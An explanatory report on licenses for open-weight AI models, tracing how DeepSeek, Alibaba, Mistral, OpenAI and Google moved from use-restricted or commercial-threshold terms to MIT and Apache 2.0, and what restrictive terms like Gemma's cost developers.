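# Permissive licenses for open-weight AI models and the decline of use restrictions

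## What a model license can permit and forbid

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Developers who publish weights usually attach a license, which gives the public legal permission to use the model under set conditions. From 2022 on, many developers used the license to ban uses such as harassment, disinformation or military work.

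By 2026 five well-known developers (DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France, OpenAI and Google in the United States) were publishing strong models under the MIT License or the Apache License 2.0, two standard software licenses that forbid no particular use. Some had earlier banned certain uses of their models. They may have dropped the bans because they judged them useless for safety, or only because the bans drove users away. The wording of the licenses is the first thing to examine in deciding between these explanations.

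### What travels with a downloaded model

The larger of the two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, gpt-oss-120b, consists of about 117 billion numbers in a download of roughly 65 gigabytes. It runs on a single high-end graphics processor. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that, as a result, determined attackers could retrain the model after release to get past its refusals, and OpenAI would be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

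A company has more control over how people use a model when it hosts the model on its own servers. Users of DeepSeek's chat service accept its *Terms of Use* by clicking or ticking a box, and DeepSeek can monitor their accounts and close them. People who have downloaded a model do not need an account to use it, so the company cannot monitor them or cut them off this way.

The developer can still send documents along with the file. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models as of 11 January 2026 on Hugging Face, the main public repository for weights. Nearly all (99.6%) had a model card, a page describing the model's abilities and limits, and 85.0% had an explicit license. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, a list of forbidden uses.

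A model card provides information but imposes no obligations. An acceptable-use policy generally binds a user only if the license or another contract incorporates it. Alibaba, for instance, has announced a usage policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues left it out of their count because neither the model cards nor the licenses refer to it. Someone could easily download Qwen without ever learning that the policy exists. The license is therefore the only instruction with legal force that comes with the model file.

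### The MIT License and Apache 2.0

The MIT License is 171 words long. *The MIT License, Line by Line* (Mitchell, 2016) describes it as a family of forms derived from wording prepared for software releases at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The standard text, in the Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License*, has three operative parts.

- **The grant.** Anyone who obtains a copy may "deal in the Software without restriction", and the text lists eight things this includes: to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell.
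- **The notice.** Every copy, or substantial portion of one, must include the copyright line and the permission text.
- **The disclaimer.** The software comes "as is", without warranty, and the authors accept no liability for what happens when people use it.

Under a permissive license, anyone may retrain a model, remove its refusals, rename it and sell it, provided only that they include the license notice.

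Apache 2.0, which dates from January 2004, gives much the same freedom as the MIT license. SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* also includes an express patent license, while the MIT text does not mention patents. Each contributor licenses any of its patents that its contribution would necessarily infringe. A company that sues anyone on the ground that the licensed work infringes a patent loses the patent license it received for that work from the day it files. Apache also requires more of people who pass the work along. They must include a copy of the license, keep existing notices, reproduce the attribution file if the work has one, and mark the files they have changed. The license gives them no right to the developer's trademarks.

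The Apache 2.0 license lets people who modify a work put "additional or different license terms" on their modifications, so a company could retrain an Apache-licensed model and ban military use of its own version. The original developer has less room to restrict use. Chae and colleagues concede that the license does not expressly bar use restrictions, but they point out that it grants broad rights and that its list of conditions for redistribution is exhaustive. On their reading, if a developer releases a model under Apache and posts a list of forbidden uses elsewhere, the two conflict, and the license will often override the list.

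### The DeepSeek License, read closely

DeepSeek's model license, dated 23 October 2023, shows what a developer has to write to forbid something (DeepSeek, 2023). A smaller version of the company's V2 model carried this license in May 2024. DeepSeek released V3 with a separate model license on 26 December 2024. It released an updated V3 under the MIT License in March 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

V3's license grants broad rights. Businesses could use the model, retrain it and charge for it. The copyright section follows Apache almost word for word, down to "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable", and the patent license, like Apache's, ends if the licensee files a patent suit over the licensed work. But these rights are subject to the license's other terms, including Attachment A, which forbids eleven uses.

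The shortest item is "For military use in any way". The list also rules out:

- breaking any applicable law or infringing anyone's lawful rights
- exploiting or harming minors
- spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others
- producing "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements"
- spreading personal information without authorization
- defaming or harassing people
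- fully automated decisions that damage a person's legal rights
- manipulating vulnerable groups in ways likely to cause harm
- discriminating on the basis of social behavior or personality
- discriminating on the basis of legally protected characteristics.

The restrictions differ in what a licensor would have to show. The ban on false information depends on the user's purpose, while the bans on discrimination cover any use with a discriminatory effect, whatever the user intended. The military ban is unqualified, so on its face it would cover even harmless uses, such as an army clerk translating a menu with V3. The list doesn't mention biological weapons or malicious software, which would fall under the general ban on unlawful use, or under the military ban if an army were involved.

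Restrictions that bound only the first person to download the model would achieve little, so the license includes a flow-down clause, which requires anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. Section 4(a) requires that person to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement that governs the model, and to notify later users. Section 5 also requires licensees to make all their users comply. If a start-up retrains V3 and sells the result to a bank, for example, it may set its own price and most of its own terms, but it must write DeepSeek's restrictions into the contract. If the bank then offers the model to its customers as a chatbot, that also counts as distribution under the license, so the bank must bind its customers to the same restrictions.

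The restrictions can also apply to models that contain none of DeepSeek's weights. The license counts as a derivative any model trained on V3's output to perform similarly to V3, a technique called distillation.

DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that violates the license, but it doesn't describe how it would do this to a file on another person's computer. No clause expressly ends the copyright license when a user breaches Attachment A. Chinese law governs the agreement, and the courts of Hangzhou have exclusive jurisdiction.

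The chain described in section 4(a) works only if everyone who passes the model on copies the terms, and many people do not copy restrictive ones. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licenses across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects, and found that developers had dropped restrictive clauses and relicensed under permissive terms in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million Hugging Face models, found that licenses also tend to drift from restrictive to permissive as people build new models on old ones. Neither result is specific to DeepSeek, and "restrictive" covers commercial conditions as well as bans on misuse.

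### Where the restrictions came from

Most of the language in DeepSeek's license comes from a template that BigScience (2022) published on 18 August 2022. The license's preamble, definitions and flow-down clause repeat the template, often word for word. BigScience was an open research collaboration that built BLOOM, a large multilingual language model. Its template belongs to a family called Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL.

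This family of licenses goes back to the RAIL Initiative, which a group of researchers and lawyers founded in 2019. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) set out the reasoning. A developer worried about misuse could hold a model back, as OpenAI at first did with the full version of GPT-2, or publish it and lose control over its use. Ethical guidelines were not enforceable and legislation was slow, but licenses already limited what people could do with software. A developer could add conditions on conduct and sue users who broke them for breach of contract or infringement of intellectual property. The paper acknowledged that the owner would have to detect violations and bring the lawsuits.

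The RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL* defines a RAIL as a license that restricts certain uses and requires everyone downstream to keep at least the same restrictions. The first such licenses covered source code and finished applications. The RAIL Initiative describes BLOOM's license, which BigScience (2022) dated 19 May 2022, as the first open license made specifically for a machine-learning model. The license restricted only the model and left BLOOM's source code under ordinary open-source terms.

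BLOOM's license lists thirteen forbidden uses and DeepSeek's lists eleven, an example of how a developer can adapt the template. DeepSeek left out four of BigScience's items: a duty to disclose that text is machine-generated, and bans on impersonation, on medical advice, and on use in law enforcement, immigration or asylum. It added the military ban and the item on inappropriate content. The disclosure duty had drawn an early objection in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that BigScience member yjernite opened to collect comments. It is unclear whether DeepSeek knew of the objection.

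BigScience's August template, OpenRAIL-M, made the BLOOM terms usable for any model. The "M" stands for model, and "Open" means that the model is free of charge and that people may redistribute it if they keep the restrictions attached. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used an adapted version. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License* argued that the restrictions would deter misuse even without active enforcement, because enforcement would always remain possible. It also warned that a written restriction might sometimes not be enough.

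Adoption of RAIL terms rose quickly. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses*, found them on 1% of licensed Hugging Face repositories in September 2022 and on 24%, or 41,700 repositories, in January 2024. Much of this adoption came from image models that followed Stable Diffusion, and RAIL was only the fourth-largest license category by downloads. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found that 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models, or roughly 78,000, had licenses with use restrictions, while 61.5% had open-source licenses. If the two counts define the restricted category the same way, which is not certain, the number of restricted models nearly doubled while their share halved.

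### Five kinds of term

License conditions do quite different things, and only some of them concern misuse. People often call a license "restrictive" if it has any conditions at all.

A *use restriction* forbids a kind of conduct, whoever the user is. DeepSeek's "For military use in any way" is one.

A *revenue condition* requires large companies to pay, sign an agreement or display a name. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 has such terms, which *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) summarizes as naming duties and, "for very large platforms", a need for separate permission. The licenses of Kimi K3 and MiniMax's models are more recent examples. These conditions depend on the size of the company, not on what it does with the model.

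A *non-commercial term* forbids business use of the model. Legaltech News (2025) quotes a typical phrase, "non-commercial research purposes only". Developers can combine terms. For example, the Canadian company Cohere has released models under a non-commercial license with an acceptable-use addendum.

A *territorial exclusion* withholds permission in certain places. Contractor and colleagues note that ordinary software licenses sometimes contain one, "restricting use of the software to specific countries". Apache 2.0 and the DeepSeek License instead grant permission "worldwide".

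The last kind of term is a *bare duty to obey the law*. The only operative line in OpenAI's *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss, which accompanies the Apache 2.0 license, is "you agree to comply with all applicable law". Hugging Face rightly called the policy "minimal", since it forbids nothing that the law does not already forbid. At most, it could give OpenAI a complaint of its own, because a user who broke the law might also be breaking a promise to the company.

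Three invented users show how far apart these terms are.

| Term | A lone operator running a scam | A lawful, non-commercial military research institute | A very large platform with an ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use restriction (DeepSeek's list) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Revenue condition | Allowed | Allowed | Needs permission |
| Non-commercial term | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
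| Territorial exclusion | Depends on the country | Depends on the country | Depends on the country |
| Duty to obey the law | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The non-commercial term forbids the scam only because it forbids nearly every use outside research. The military institute's work is lawful, so only a use restriction excludes it. A developer who replaces DeepSeek's list of restrictions with OpenAI's one line gives up that kind of ban.

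### Why a license with use restrictions is not open source

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that approves licenses, maintains the definition of "open source". Clause 6 of *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) prohibits a license from restricting anyone's use of a program "in a specific field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. MIT and Apache 2.0 meet this requirement, but the DeepSeek License and every RAIL fail it because military work and medical advice are also fields of endeavor.

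The clause's drafters said they wanted to stop "license traps" that kept open-source software out of commercial use, and they wanted businesses to join the community. The clause was meant to rule out non-commercial terms, but its general wording also rules out bans on misuse, such as for weapons or fraud. McDuff and colleagues trace the same conflict to the older idea of free software, whose first freedom is to run a program for any purpose.

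Other clauses cover most of the remaining terms. Clause 5 bars discrimination against persons or groups, which seems to exclude a condition aimed at large companies. Under its annotation on export controls, a license may remind users that they must obey the law, but it may not include the export restrictions in its own terms. A reminder like OpenAI's one line is therefore much easier to reconcile with open source than a territorial exclusion. Clause 10 is aimed at licenses that users must click to accept, which is how DeepSeek's hosted service gets its users' agreement.

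A permissive license alone does not make a model fully open source. Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's separate definition for AI, released in 2024, also requires the training code and information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that supplied the data recipe the definition requires. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accordingly prefers the term "open-weight" for most public releases. Its table of release options lists BLOOM in a separate row, as a model whose developers published the weights, data and code but restricted how people may use them.

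## What five developers changed, and the reasons they gave

Between June 2024 and April 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, OpenAI and Google all put major open-weight models under the MIT License or Apache 2.0. DeepSeek and Google had previously banned a list of harmful uses. Alibaba had mainly required very large companies to ask permission, and Mistral had mainly kept businesses from using some of its models without paying. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model since 2019, so it had no recent license to relax.

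| Developer | Earlier terms | New terms | Reason the company gave | Safety in the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Eleven forbidden uses | MIT, January 2025 | Non-standard licenses burden developers | None |
| Google | Its own terms, with a prohibited-use policy | Apache 2.0, April 2026 | Autonomy, control and clarity for developers | None |
| Alibaba | Permission needed above 100 million monthly users | Apache 2.0 for most models from June 2024, for all Qwen3 models in April 2025 | Faster adoption, and later easier research | Test results for one Qwen2 model |
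| Mistral | Research license for some models | Apache 2.0, renewed January 2025 | Little at first, later the benefit to developers | None |
| OpenAI | No open-weight language model since GPT-2 | Apache 2.0 and a one-line duty to obey the law, August 2025 | Wider access, innovation and American influence | Discussed at length |

### DeepSeek and the burden on developers

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that it rated on a par with OpenAI's o1, under the MIT License. It had released V3 with the list of eleven forbidden uses 25 days earlier. DeepSeek (2025) included a "License Update!" in its English announcement and invited developers to "Distill & commercialize freely!"

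DeepSeek explained the change in a longer press release, which Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version* reproduces in English. The company said it had designed its old license for large open models, "drawing on industry best practices", but that experience had shown that non-standard licenses "may increase the cognitive burden on developers". It would now use the MIT License for all its repositories, including the weights. An updated V3 followed in March.

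DeepSeek was objecting to unfamiliar wording. Most programmers already know what the MIT License requires, but they would have to read DeepSeek's own license to learn its terms. The "best practices" were probably the Responsible AI Licenses, since DeepSeek had copied much of its license from BigScience's template. The license still wasn't standard, because DeepSeek had changed the list of bans, and even developers who knew the template had to check what was different.

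DeepSeek described the benefit in commercial terms, writing that the MIT License "imposes no restrictions on commercial use and requires no application for usage". But the old license had already allowed commercial use. More importantly, a company that passes on R1 no longer has to write the eleven bans into its contracts and only has to include the MIT notice. DeepSeek didn't mention the bans, let alone claim that they had failed or were impossible to enforce.

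DeepSeek also relaxed its rules on distillation, which the old license had allowed only if the bans carried over to the new model. With R1, DeepSeek expressly allowed people to train other models by distillation, and it changed the user agreement for its hosted service to match. It released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1, and rated the 32-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions as comparable to OpenAI's o1-mini.

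Neither text discusses safety. Launch announcements are mostly advertising, so DeepSeek may have considered it privately. But R1 was the stronger reasoner and had the looser license, so the company evidently wasn't reserving its strictest terms for its most capable models.

### Google's three reasons for Gemma 4

Google is the other company that dropped a list of forbidden uses. It released its earlier Gemma models under the Gemma Terms of Use, which bound users to a Prohibited Use Policy. Like DeepSeek, Google required anyone who passed the models on to pass on the restrictions too.

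On 2 April 2026, Google released Gemma 4, a family of models with up to 31 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) presents this as the first Gemma release under that license and gives three reasons for the choice.

- **Autonomy.** Researchers and developers can build on the models and modify them "however they see fit".
- **Control.** Organizations can run the models privately on their own machines, without depending on a cloud service.
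- **Clarity.** Developers get familiar terms and no longer have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service".

The second reason has little to do with the license, since people could already download Gemma models and run them privately before Google adopted Apache 2.0. The third is close to DeepSeek's argument about standard wording. Only the first relates to what people may do with a model, but there Google wrote about "breakthrough innovations" and didn't explain why it no longer needed to prohibit harmful uses.

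Google also reported that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants. Almost all of this happened under the old terms, which had worried some potential adopters but had not prevented wide adoption. Google's examples included public projects, such as one that automates state licensing in Ukraine. An agency that builds a public service on a model has an interest in clear terms that won't change.

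The announcement contains nothing about safety. It appeared on Google's open-source blog, where readers expect licensing news, so the omission is weak evidence of how Google weighed the risks.

Other companies' pages are less clear about whether the Prohibited Use Policy still applies. NVIDIA offers a 2026 Gemma model through a trial service and gives its own trial terms and open model license as the governing terms. Under "Additional Information," it also lists Apache 2.0, the Gemma Terms of Use and the Gemma Prohibited Use Policy. A developer who reads that page could reasonably conclude that the old bans are still in force.

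A separate list of forbidden uses probably doesn't bind someone who downloads Gemma 4 weights under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 often overrides such a list, and their reading would apply here too. NVIDIA may have carried over its references to the list from its pages for older Gemma models. People who use NVIDIA's trial service still have to follow NVIDIA's terms, whatever Google's license permits.

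Google announced Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4 but announced no license change for earlier Gemma models. The old terms presumably still cover those models and the many variants people built from them.

### Alibaba's threshold for large companies

Alibaba Cloud's first Qwen license, the *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), had no list of forbidden uses and defined a licensee as someone using the model "for any purpose and in any field of use". Its main restriction was that companies using Qwen commercially had to request a separate license if their product or service had more than 100 million monthly active users.

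The agreement also prohibited anyone from using Qwen or its output to improve another large language model, unless that model was based on Qwen. This was a use restriction in form, since it prohibited an activity regardless of who the user was, but it protected Alibaba against competitors by barring rival laboratories from using Qwen's answers as training data. Nothing specifically prevented a weapons company from using Qwen for design work.

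The closest thing to a ban on misuse in Alibaba's earlier license was a duty to comply with applicable laws and regulations. Unlike OpenAI's later one-line policy, the license stated a remedy. If a user breached any term, Alibaba could end the agreement, and the user then had to delete the model and stop using it. Users also had to cover Alibaba's liability for third-party claims over their use of the model. Apache 2.0 has no general duty to obey the law and no comparable right to end the license when someone misuses the model. By adopting it, Alibaba gave up some legal power over users who broke the law, as well as its threshold for large companies.

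Alibaba changed its Qwen licenses in stages. When it released Qwen2 on 7 June 2024, it moved the models with 0.5 billion, 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 57 billion parameters to Apache 2.0 but kept the original license for the largest, which has 72 billion. *Qwen2-VL* (Willison, 2024) quotes the company's explanation of the new licenses.

The Qwen team hoped that greater openness would speed up applications and commercial use around the world, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen2 sets new standards for open source language models*. The team also reported a safety test using unsafe requests in several languages, in which Qwen2-72B-Instruct performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 and much better than a Mistral model. Qwen2-72B-Instruct kept the old license, however, and Alibaba did not offer the result as a reason for relaxing the terms on the other models.

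Three months later, Alibaba released Qwen2.5. Alibaba Cloud put all the open models under Apache 2.0 except those with 3 billion and 72 billion parameters, and gave no reason for the exceptions. A separate Alibaba Cloud overview lists the 3-billion-parameter model under a Qwen Research License and the 72-billion-parameter model under a new Qwen License.

Commercial value is a more likely explanation for this arrangement than safety. Alibaba singled out the 3-billion-parameter model as unusually capable for its size, and the 72-billion-parameter model was its open flagship. Safety can't easily explain why Alibaba kept the 3-billion-parameter model under a research license while releasing much larger and stronger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0.

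Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* of 19 September 2024 kept the threshold of 100 million users but dropped the ban on using Qwen to improve rival models. Anyone who used Qwen to build or improve a model and then made that model available now had to display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in the documentation.

| | Alibaba's 2023 license | Alibaba's 2024 license | Apache 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
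| Commercial use in a product with over 100 million monthly users | Needs permission | Needs permission | Allowed |
| Using the model to improve a rival language model | Forbidden | Allowed with a "Qwen" label | Allowed |
| Illegal use | Breach, and Alibaba may end the license | Breach, and Alibaba may end the license | No specific term |
| List of forbidden uses | None | None | None |

Alibaba dropped the threshold for its next generation, Qwen3, which it announced in April 2025 with a flagship of 235 billion parameters. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, 2025) lists Apache 2.0 as the license for every model in the family and gives the purpose as "to facilitate reproducibility and community-driven research and development". In the launch announcement, the Qwen team wrote that it wanted to help researchers, developers and organizations build new products, but did not discuss safety.

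DeepSeek had meanwhile released R1 under the MIT License, and the Qwen team compared its new flagship with R1 in the same announcement. A large company choosing between the two would have had a reason to avoid a Qwen model that required permission. Alibaba did not name DeepSeek's license as a reason for its decision, so the influence of competition is an inference from the timing.

### Mistral's return to Apache 2.0

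Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, under the permissive Apache 2.0 license in September 2023. It later released some stronger models under the Mistral Research License, which allowed research and other non-commercial use. Businesses needed a separate commercial license from Mistral to use them.

A bank that wanted to use an MRL model to detect fraud therefore needed a deal with Mistral. Any business could avoid the restriction by paying, so its main purpose was probably not to prevent misuse.

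Mistral AI released a model with 24 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 on 30 January 2025. The company wrote in *Mistral Small 3* (2025) that it was renewing its commitment to Apache for its general-purpose models and would "progressively move away from MRL-licensed models". People would be free to modify the new models and use them "in any capacity".

Mistral did not explain why, but the same announcement describes what it still planned to sell. Customers who needed greater speed, knowledge of a particular field or a specialized skill such as code completion could buy additional commercial models. Mistral would also host its Apache-licensed models and help companies install and customize them. It could afford to give up license fees on general-purpose models if the free models brought in customers for its paid models and services.

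Mistral also described users of the sort that a non-commercial license excludes. Financial companies were already testing the model for fraud detection, healthcare providers for triaging patients, and manufacturers for controlling devices. Mistral recommended that organizations with sensitive data run the model locally.

Mistral made the announcement ten days after DeepSeek released R1. It called R1 "a great and complementary piece of open-source technology" and said these were exciting days for the open-source community. As with Alibaba, the timing suggests competitive pressure but does not prove it.

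Mistral extended the policy to a much larger model on 2 December 2025. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) covers Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, and three small models with 3 billion to 14 billion. The company released all four under Apache 2.0, including Large 3, which it described as its most capable model to date.

This time the company gave reasons. It wrote that open release "empowers the developer community" and that Large 3 would give businesses and developers a strong base for customization. It also appealed to transparency, accessibility and collective progress. It ended the announcement by advertising a paid service that trains customized models for organizations. It did not discuss the risk of misuse in either announcement.

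### OpenAI had nothing to relax

OpenAI adopted the same license, but after years of offering its newer language models only as hosted services. Its last open-weight language model before gpt-oss was GPT-2, from 2019, though it had since published other kinds of model, including Whisper, which transcribes speech. In 2025 it therefore had to decide whether to release weights at all, as well as which license to use.

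Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had signaled the change in a question-and-answer session on Reddit. Willison quotes him as saying he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that the matter was not its highest priority.

On 31 March 2025, Altman announced that an open model would follow within months, which Fortune (2025) called "a pretty big about-face". He also promised to avoid restrictive terms, writing that OpenAI would "not do anything silly" such as barring a service with more than 700 million monthly active users from using it. The Decoder took this as an obvious dig at Meta, whose Llama license contains that limit. OpenAI also promised to evaluate the model's safety before releasing it.

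Altman's example was a revenue condition, so the remark does not show what he thought of use restrictions. OpenAI's position on those became clear only with the release.

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under Apache 2.0, with a two-sentence usage policy. In the first sentence, OpenAI says it aims for people to use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically", while giving them as much control as possible over how they use them. The second requires users to obey the law, so the policy allows any lawful use, including military work.

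OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) described the license only as "flexible" but gave several reasons for publishing the weights. OpenAI said open models would lower barriers for emerging markets and for organizations without the money or flexibility to use proprietary models, let governments and companies run AI on their own equipment, and support research and innovation. It also gave a geopolitical reason, that broad access to American open-weight models "helps expand democratic AI rails".

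Competition from China probably also influenced the choice of license. VentureBeat pointed out that several Chinese developers had released Apache-licensed models in the preceding weeks, and it judged the Apache license friendlier to businesses than Meta's. A company comparing the models could have rejected OpenAI's if its license had contained unusual conditions.

Of the five announcements, only OpenAI's connects safety with the decision to release. The company called safety "of particular importance for open models" and wrote that its adversarial fine-tuning tests had informed the decision to publish. Its argument depends on what the models can do, even if an attacker fine-tunes them. OpenAI evidently did not consider a list of forbidden uses necessary for these two models, though it did not argue that such a list would be ineffective.

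### What the changes have in common

DeepSeek and Google provide the most direct evidence about use restrictions, since each dropped its list of forbidden uses. Both gave developers' convenience as the reason. Neither claimed, or offered evidence, that the bans had failed to prevent harm.

The other changes are weaker evidence about the value of such bans. Alibaba's threshold and Mistral's research license mostly protected the companies' income, so removing them was mainly a commercial decision. Alibaba said it made the first change to speed up commercial use, which fits this well. OpenAI's case shows that a company can take the risks of open weights seriously and still choose not to write a list of forbidden uses, but it doesn't show that OpenAI tried such a list and found it useless.

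The announcements are also limited evidence of why the companies changed their licenses. The companies wrote them to attract developers, who are unlikely to be won over by an account of how someone might misuse the product. A company that had concluded its restrictions did nothing for safety would have little reason to say so. It would have even less reason to say that it still thought the restrictions useful but dropped them because they drove away too many users.

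### Developers that kept restrictions

Meta did not follow the five with Llama. Its license kept the condition for services with more than 700 million monthly active users, the kind of condition that Altman mocked. VentureBeat describes it as a requirement to obtain a paid license. The license also incorporates an acceptable-use policy that binds users of every size. The policy contains the kind of ban that DeepSeek and Google abandoned, including bans on military uses and help with weapons.

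Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, put even more kinds of restrictions in the license for its Hunyuan models. The version it published in late 2024 required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to get permission and made an acceptable-use policy binding. Like Alibaba's first license, it prohibited using the models to improve competing ones. It also excluded the European Union from the territory it covered.

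Cohere also restricts use, through a non-commercial license and an acceptable-use addendum. Meta and Tencent kept written bans on misuse despite facing the same complaints about non-standard terms and the same difficulty controlling downloaded weights, which shows that the move to permissive licenses was a choice.

### The licenses in late 2026

DeepSeek has continued to use the MIT License for much larger models. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, reported that the company released previews of two V4 models under this license on 24 April 2026. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up 865 gigabytes. Willison thought it was the largest open-weight model at the time.

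DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, released in October, also uses the MIT License. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) considered this notable because other developers' licenses seemed to be getting "more bespoke and exclusionary". They also reported a US government order that restricts DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement. The MIT License cannot override such an order because it grants only the developer's permission.

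Alibaba released the first open Qwen4 model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026 (merve and Yakefu, 2026, *Welcome Qwen 4*). Qwen lists its license as Apache 2.0. Alibaba does not use Apache for all the weights it publishes, however. Qwen3.8-Max is among the 2026 models with special terms for large companies.

Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026. Mistral Large 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models, both from 2025, have the same license. Newer American developers have adopted it too. In October 2026, Brand and Lambert described Reflection's Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model, as the strongest American open model under a permissive license.

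On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek publicly addressed the subject it had left out in January 2025, publishing a policy for deciding whether to release a model's weights at all. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, based on how a new model compares with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model in an area, DeepSeek can release it after its usual assessment. If it matches or exceeds that model, the company must do further analysis, reduce the risks and get approval from its ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the world's leading models, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights.

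According to Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, DeepSeek reasons that a developer has less control over a model once the weights are public, and that the safeguards on its own servers do not come with the download. DeepSeek responded by putting controls before release rather than restoring its list of forbidden uses. It still publishes its weights mainly under the MIT License, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

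## What use restrictions cost a developer

When DeepSeek and Google replaced their lists of forbidden uses with standard licenses, both said standard terms were easier for developers. Neither explained how such a list leads a developer to choose another model. Google's earlier Gemma terms, which still apply to older Gemma models, show how this can happen.

### The old Gemma terms

The *Gemma Terms of Use*, which Google last changed the day before it released Gemma 4, bind anyone who uses, alters or shares any part of an older Gemma model. They apply even if that person never clicked a button to accept them, and no matter who supplied the copy.

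Most of the bans are on a separate web page, Google's *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*. The terms incorporate this policy by reference, so anyone who violates it also breaches the contract. The terms also ban unlawful use.

Anyone who passes a Gemma model on must:

- write the use restrictions into any agreement that governs the model, "as an enforceable provision", and notify later users of them
- give every recipient a copy of Google's terms
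- mark any files they have changed
- include a short notice file, unless they only offer the model as a hosted service.

Gemma's license first requires developers to pass its use restrictions on to their own users, through what is called a flow-down clause. As in DeepSeek's old license, this requirement also covers hosted services and models trained on Gemma's output to perform like Gemma.

Under the Gemma terms, Google may restrict, "remotely or otherwise", any use that it "reasonably believes" violates them. If a user breaches any term, Google may end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy of Gemma and every model derived from it. Google accepts almost no liability, and any dispute must go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California.

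### How a company comes to choose another model

Suppose a small company sells software to lenders. It wants to build an older Gemma model into a desktop program that reads loan applications and recommends a decision.

If the model had an MIT or Apache license, the company could probably approve it in minutes, since most software businesses already use many components under those licenses. With Gemma, a lawyer has to read two unfamiliar documents. That review may cost more than the company wanted to spend on trying a model, and the engineers may switch to a permissively licensed one before the lawyer finishes.

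The lawyer then finds that the policy lists "making automated decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being", with finance as the first example. This looks like a ban on the company's product, but Google put the item under a heading about content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so the policy may ban only deceptive decisions. It is also unclear whether a program makes a decision if it only recommends one and leaves the final choice to a loan officer.

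Other items are just as hard to apply. The policy bans content that "may have unfair or adverse impacts on people", which could cover every loan rejection, since each one adversely affects the applicant. It bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, with no exception for lawful fraud detection. It also bans attempts to get around safety filters, with no exception for researchers who want to find and report weaknesses.

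Google's broad wording is understandable, because nobody can list every harmful use of a general-purpose model in advance. But it mainly burdens honest users. A company that makes software for lenders may give up a legitimate product because it can't rule out a breach of the terms, while a scammer is unlikely to check whether they allow phishing.

Even a favorable legal opinion might not last. Google "reserves the right to update" the policy, and neither document obliges it to give notice or to exempt products already on sale. Google could therefore ban a use after a company had built a business on it. Doing so would anger Google's own users, which gives it a commercial reason not to, but a cautious buyer can't rely on that. The Apache license, by contrast, is irrevocable for the version someone has received, except as its patent clause provides.

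The company could also lose months of work if it breached the terms. If Google ended the agreement, the company would have to delete the version of Gemma it had retrained on loan documents as well as the original. The terms give it no period to correct the breach. When a product depends on a model, even a small chance of losing that model may outweigh a modest advantage in quality.

The company must also worry about its customers' conduct. The policy forbids users to "allow others to use" Gemma for the banned purposes, but it doesn't explain how much a supplier must do to prevent this. Putting the bans in a contract may be enough, or the supplier may have to investigate complaints. The maker of an offline desktop program can't see what lenders do with it. If the company adds monitoring, it may lose the customers who wanted an offline program because their data is confidential.

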